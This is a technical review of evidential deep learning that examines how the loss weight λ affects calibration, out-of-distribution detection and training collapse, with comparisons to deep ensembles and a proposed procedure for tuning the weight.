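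On CIFAR-10, the new method had a higher AUROC than the ensemble on all three unfamiliar datasets. Tang and colleagues give its average as 91.3, but the three scores average 89.7, so its lead over the next-best evidential method is 1.4 points. At a threshold that catches 95% of the target cases, its false-positive rate on CIFAR-100 images was higher than the ensemble's (65.6% against 60.0%).

Tang and colleagues also claim to prove that 1 is the optimal number to add to the evidence. Their upper limit on the error for new data rises with the added number, and they allow only numbers of at least 1, so adding 1 gives the smallest upper limit. The proof therefore depends on that restriction, and reducing the upper limit does not guarantee a smaller error.

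### Ensembles by the same standard

A deep ensemble does not automatically match the reference distribution either. Its spread reflects only the starting weights and the order of the data. In linear regression, where the loss normally has a single minimum, all members would reach the same solution and the spread would be zero, even with only ten training cases, when a new sample of ten could give a very different line. A neural network's loss has many minima, so the ensemble's spread is not zero, but nothing guarantees that it matches the variation between samples.

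The training sets in cross-validation differ only slightly from one another. For a simple average, the variance between the members of a 20-fold ensemble is a nineteenth of the variance between new datasets of full size, so the standard deviation is more than four times too small. In real networks, random starting weights widen the spread by an amount that depends on the network and the training method. The Gaussian flux ensemble could therefore still understate the epistemic uncertainty.

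Shen and colleagues argue that epistemic uncertainty needs some randomness in the model, as in an ensemble. They acknowledge that this assumes that, as data accumulate, the members come to agree on familiar inputs but keep disagreeing on unfamiliar ones. The blood-cell test shows that the second part of this assumption can fail. On one of the three unfamiliar image sets, the ensemble's AUROC was 44, so it was usually more certain about an unfamiliar image than about a blood-cell image.

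## How the evidential loss weight affects calibration

In theory, the loss weight λ determines how much evidence an ideally trained network outputs. Real networks do not reach that ideal, so the effect of λ also depends on how the penalty affects each training step. A value that works well on one task can give uncertainties that are too large or too small on another, or stop the network from learning.

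### How the penalty acts in regression

For a forecast $\gamma$ and an outcome $y$, the penalty of Amini and colleagues is $\lambda|y-\gamma|(2\nu+\alpha)$. Training moves each output in the direction that lowers the loss, by an amount that depends on the slope of the loss. The penalty has these slopes:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\nu}=2\lambda|y-\gamma|,\qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial\alpha}=\lambda|y-\gamma|,\qquad \left|\frac{\partial}{\partial\gamma}\right|=\lambda(2\nu+\alpha).$$

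A larger λ therefore lowers $\nu$, most of all where errors are large. The epistemic variance is the aleatoric variance divided by $\nu$, so it also rises most there.

Even a small λ can have a large effect, because the likelihood part of the loss changes only slowly with $\nu$. The table gives the slopes with respect to $\nu$ for the earlier example, where $\alpha=3$, $\beta=2$, $\nu=4$ and the total standard deviation is about 1.1. A positive slope pushes $\nu$ down.

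| Error | Likelihood part | Penalty, λ = 0.01 | Penalty, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.025 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.053 | 0.04 | 0.4 |

For a typical error of 1, a λ of 0.01 already pushes $\nu$ down five times as strongly as the data do. The fall slows as $\nu$ approaches zero because the softplus function that keeps $\nu$ positive flattens out there. At $\nu=0.1$, the same slope of the loss with respect to $\nu$ changes the network's raw output only a tenth as much as at $\nu=4$. The final value of $\nu$ therefore depends on the length of training as well as on λ.

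Pushing $\alpha$ down makes the tails of the forecast heavier. If the scale of the Student-t distribution is fixed and $\alpha$ falls from 3 to 1.1, the 90% interval widens by about 40%, but the standard deviation becomes 2.7 times as large. Anyone who uses that standard deviation to compute Gaussian intervals will get intervals that are far too wide, even if the Student-t intervals are only a little too wide. Values of $\alpha$ close to 1 might also explain some of the unrealistic extremes in the weather study.

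Finally, the penalty pulls the forecast $\gamma$ towards the observation. For an error of 1 in the same example, the likelihood part of the loss has a slope of 1.17, and the penalty adds 0.11 when λ is 0.01 and 1.1 when λ is 0.1. A large λ therefore makes the loss behave partly like an absolute-error loss, which can change the forecasts' accuracy as well as their uncertainty.

### How the penalty acts in classification

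The penalty of Sensoy and colleagues applies only to evidence for the wrong classes. Suppose an untrained network outputs one unit of evidence for every class, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the average probability of the correct class. Without a penalty, the upward push on the correct class equals the total downward push on all the wrong ones. The penalty adds only to the downward push. The table shows how many times stronger the downward push then is:

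| Classes | Weight 0.01 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.01 | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 1.3 | 3.9 | 30 |
| 1,024 | 4.0 | 31 | 298 |

The outputs for all classes share most of the network's weights, so when the downward push is much stronger, the quickest way to lower the loss is to reduce the evidence for every class, including the correct one. Sensoy and colleagues raised the loss weight gradually to try to avoid this. The table also suggests why the loss weight mattered little for four precipitation types, and why it is unwise to copy one from a task with a different number of classes.

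A network that loses its evidence early may not recover it. Pandey, Choi and Yu (2025), in *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models*, show this from the slope of the same loss with respect to the raw output $o_k$ for class $k$:

$$\left(\frac1S-\frac{y_k}{\alpha_k}\right)\frac{\partial e_k}{\partial o_k}.$$

If the network converts raw outputs to evidence by setting negative values to zero, the last factor is zero for every negative output. A training case with no evidence for any class then has no effect on the weights. With softplus or an exponential function, the factor becomes very small but not exactly zero. An ordinary classifier, by contrast, receives the strongest correction when it gives the correct class a probability near zero.

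Pandey and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a training set of four handwritten digits. Even without a penalty, an evidential network learned only two of them and assigned almost no evidence to the other two, so its accuracy stayed at 50%. An ordinary classifier learned all four. In a larger training set, a case stuck with almost no evidence may recover by chance, because other cases keep changing the shared weights. But the more cases a strong early penalty pushes into this state, the fewer remain for the network to learn from.

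Raising the weight gradually does not help if the final weight is too high. Pandey and colleagues raised it over ten epochs, as Sensoy and colleagues did, and tested several final weights on CIFAR-100. With a final weight of 1, accuracy was 34.3%, compared with about 76% for the best evidential networks in their main results. They also added a term that pushes up the raw output for the correct class when it is negative, most strongly when there is no evidence. With this term, accuracy at the same weight was about 70%.

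### Calibration at different weights

The network with 34.3% accuracy had an ECE of 1.6%, while the repaired one had an ECE of 26.4%. Pandey and colleagues explain that the first network gave nearly equal probabilities to all classes for many images, which is calibrated but useless, like a climatological forecast. The repaired network classified far more images correctly but was underconfident. If underconfidence accounted for all of its calibration error, its average confidence was about 44%.

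As with high dropout rates, choosing by ECE alone would favour the network that had learned less. Negative log-likelihood partly guards against this, because a network that assigns equal probabilities to all 100 classes gets a poor score of 4.6 on every image.

Apart from this collapse, a higher weight made the CIFAR-100 networks steadily more underconfident. The heart-scan networks of Dawood and colleagues were still overconfident at much higher weights, 40 for detecting faulty images and 30 for diagnosis. Their tasks had only two and five classes, which may partly explain this. Adding a second loss term aimed directly at calibration lowered the ECE for faulty images from 0.28 to 0.23 with the weight still at 40, but left it at 0.16 for diagnosis. When a network stays overconfident at the highest weight tried, adding such a term may be better than raising the weight further.

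In regression, Amini and colleagues found too little uncertainty when the loss weight λ was low and too much when it was high. They trained networks on points from the curve $y=x^3$ with inputs between −4 and 4, then examined their predictions between −6 and 6. Outside the training range, the epistemic uncertainty fell towards zero as λ did, and raising λ inflated it. They considered 0.01 a good choice. The aleatoric uncertainty stayed constant as λ changed, but Meinert and colleagues later repeated the experiment and found that it was far too small.

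Amini and colleagues used a λ of 0.1, ten times as large, to estimate distances in photographs. The evidential networks had an average calibration error of 0.033, compared with 0.048 for ensembles and 0.126 for Monte Carlo dropout. This is a good result for the evidential method, but each ensemble member output a distance without a variance, so the ensembles' intervals left out the noise.

The most detailed recent sweep comes from drug discovery. Hong, Ku and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Protein-Ligand Binding Affinity Prediction via Reliability-Aware Multi-Engine Fusion*, combined four existing programs that predict how strongly a molecule binds to a protein. They converted each program's score into an evidential forecast and merged the four, giving more weight to the forecasts with more evidence. Calibration error was lowest at the smallest λ they tried:

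| λ | Calibration error |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.014 |
| 0.005 | 0.027 |
| 0.01 | 0.042 |
| 0.05 | 0.078 |

An even smaller λ might have done better. These values of λ do not carry over directly to a single network, because λ here multiplies five penalties, one for each program and one for the merged forecast.

For the enzyme CDK2, by contrast, raising λ improved the calibration of Gruich and colleagues' overconfident network. Both tasks concern how molecules act on proteins, so similar subject matter is not enough to justify copying a weight from one task to the other. The choice of weight should depend on whether the network's uncertainties are initially too small or too large.

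### One weight for several purposes

Hong and colleagues found that the mean absolute error was lowest at a λ of 0.01, but the calibration error there was three times as high as at 0.001. The penalty adds an absolute-error term to the loss, which affects the central forecast and may explain this result.

Detecting unfamiliar inputs can require yet another loss weight. In *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, Shen and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with weights of 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, and tested how well the networks' uncertainty estimates identified images from four other datasets. The smaller the weight, the better the average AUROC. The networks' estimates of aleatoric uncertainty also changed with the weight, although the images were the same.

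The detection result fits the fixed-target theorem, according to which the total evidence for a familiar image should approach 10 at the largest loss weight and 10,000 at the smallest. If the evidence for unfamiliar images stays near zero, a smaller weight widens the gap between the two groups, so random variation in the outputs is less likely to mix them up.

But the smallest weight does not necessarily give the best-calibrated probabilities. With ten classes, an ideally trained network can give its top class a probability of at most 55% when the weight λ is 0.1, 92% when it is 0.01 and 99.9% when it is 0.0001. The 55% limit makes the network badly underconfident about easy photographs. A weight of 0.0001 barely limits this probability, so a network that has memorised its training labels can be as overconfident as an ordinary classifier. The best weight for calibration may lie in between,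 at a point that depends on how overconfident the network would otherwise be.

Smaller weights can also make detection worse. Pandey and colleagues slightly altered CIFAR-100 photographs to mislead the network. Without a penalty, the network's accuracy fell as the alterations grew stronger, but $u$ stayed low, so it gave no warning. A higher weight raised $u$ for the altered images but reduced accuracy. In the regression experiment of Amini and colleagues, a weight near zero removed the warning outside the training range.

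These results differ partly because the studies penalised different kinds of evidence. Shen and colleagues penalised evidence for every class, so their loss weight set the level of evidence for familiar images. Pandey and colleagues penalised only evidence for wrong classes, and without that penalty their networks could produce strong evidence for almost anything.

A modeller with two aims can choose λ for one and meet the other by rescaling after training. In regression, one can choose λ for how well the uncertainty ranks cases, then correct the width of the intervals with standard scaling, which leaves the ranking unchanged. In classification, one can choose λ for detecting unfamiliar inputs and apply temperature scaling to the average probabilities, while still using the original $u$ for detection. None of these sweeps tested such a combination.

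### How to tune the weight

Schreck and colleagues recommend choosing the design first and then λ. With 20 candidate designs and five weights, this takes 25 training runs instead of 100. This order is reasonable when λ has little effect on the central forecasts. For classification with many classes, λ should be fixed at a low value while the designs are compared, because a higher penalty might stop a good design from learning and make it look bad.

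The search can follow a rule from *Enforcing Calibration in Multi-Output Probabilistic Regression with Pre-rank Regularization* (2025). That study also adds a weighted penalty to the loss to improve calibration, though it does not use evidential networks. For each dataset, it trains a model at several weights, including zero, and compares them on validation data. It rejects any weight that makes the energy score, a proper score for several quantities at once, more than 10% worse than at zero. It then picks the remaining weight with the lowest calibration error.

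For an evidential network, the steps would be:

1. Standardise the outcomes.
2. Train at widely spaced weights, such as 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1.
3. Reject weights that make a proper score, such as the CRPS or the negative log-likelihood, much worse than at zero.
4. Choose the best-calibrated of the remaining networks, and try more extreme weights if the best one is at the end of the range.
5. Measure the final calibration on data that played no part in the choice.

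The limit on the proper score should exclude collapsed networks like the one on CIFAR-100. Extending the range of weights matters because 45 of the 70 searches in the pre-rank study ended at the largest weight available. If a network forecasts several quantities, each may need its own weight, as the three fluxes did in the weather study.

Random variation between training runs makes it harder to choose a weight. Hong and colleagues trained a plain evidential network 20 times with different random seeds. Its calibration error averaged 0.052, with a standard deviation of 0.027. That standard deviation is about as large as the difference in calibration error between weights of 0.001 and 0.01 in their merged model. With one run per weight, a modeller could easily pick a weight that did well by chance. Three runs per weight would reduce the standard error of each average to about 0.015, but would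 require three times as much training.

| Approach | Networks to train | Networks run per forecast | What the tuning can correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One evidential network with standard scaling | 1 | 1 | Width of the intervals |
| Five weights, one run each | 5 | 1 | Width and ranking |
| Five weights, three runs each | 15 | 1 | Width and ranking, with less influence of chance |
| Deep ensemble of five with standard scaling | 5 | 5 | Width of the intervals |

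A tuned evidential network therefore uses less total compute than a small ensemble only if it makes enough predictions to offset the compute used to tune its loss weight. This is likely inside a climate model but unlikely if the network is only applied to a few thousand molecules.

Tuning and scaling both need held-out data. With 100 held-out cases, the measured coverage of a 90% interval has a standard error of three percentage points, so it is hard to tell a good weight from a slightly worse one. With 1,000 cases, the standard error is about one point. One hundred cases are enough to estimate the constant for standard scaling to within about 7% if the errors are Gaussian. An ensemble can produce its spread without held-out data, but needs some to check or scale it.

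After choosing λ, a modeller can return the held-out cases to the training set and retrain. Dawood and colleagues did this for heart diagnosis, with only 100 patients for training. They chose the settings by three-fold cross-validation, which makes good use of scarce data but triples the number of runs in the search.

Another option is a loss without an adjustable weight. Yoon and Kim (2025), in *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning*, replace the Dirichlet distribution with a more flexible one that can have several peaks. A network can then express that an image is probably either a 4 or a 9, but not something in between. The loss adds two squared-error terms with equal weight, and a constraint on the network's weights limits how sharply its outputs can change with the input. Yoon and Kim report that this makes the method less sensitive to its settings than other recent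 evidential methods. Equal weighting avoids the need to tune the loss weight, but it may not suit every dataset.

### When the data change

Tuning the loss weight on held-out data works only if later cases resemble that data. In the experiment with the curve $y=x^3$, the likelihood part of the loss largely determines the total uncertainty between −4 and 4. Two networks with different loss weights could therefore look equally well calibrated on held-out points from that range but differ greatly at an input of 6. Adding more validation data between −4 and 4 would not show which network was right.

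Retraining on new data with the old weight can also fail. If the standardised errors at a new measuring site are twice as large, the penalty for the same evidence doubles, which has the same effect as doubling λ. In classification, adding classes strengthens the penalty in a similar way.

Hong and colleagues tested several methods on molecules from the same collection as the training data, but from a later period, and on an independent dataset called BDB2020+. All the calibration errors were higher on the second:

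| Method | Later molecules | BDB2020+ |
|---|---|---|
| Single evidential network | 0.052 | 0.070 |
| Single network with a variance output | 0.038 | 0.082 |
| Deep ensemble with variance outputs | 0.054 | 0.104 |
| Four merged evidential forecasts | 0.015 | 0.055 |

The single evidential network was about as well calibrated as the ensemble on the first set and apparently better on the second. However, its calibration error on BDB2020+ had a standard deviation of 0.036 between runs, so the advantage could be specific to this dataset or these settings. The merged model remained the best calibrated of the four, but its error nearly quadrupled.

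A shift does not always make forecasts overconfident. Every method in the table had a smaller average error on BDB2020+ than on the later molecules, so some of the intervals may have been too wide. Raising λ in advance to counter expected overconfidence could therefore have made the calibration worse.

The best protection against a shift in the data is to choose λ on held-out data that differ from the training data in the way future data will. For weather, this could mean holding out whole years or measuring sites, and for drug discovery, holding out molecules with new core structures. If a shift happens anyway, refitting a scaling constant is much easier than searching for a new λ. A hundred labelled cases from the new site are enough to refit the constant in seconds, while the search requires retraining the network several times.
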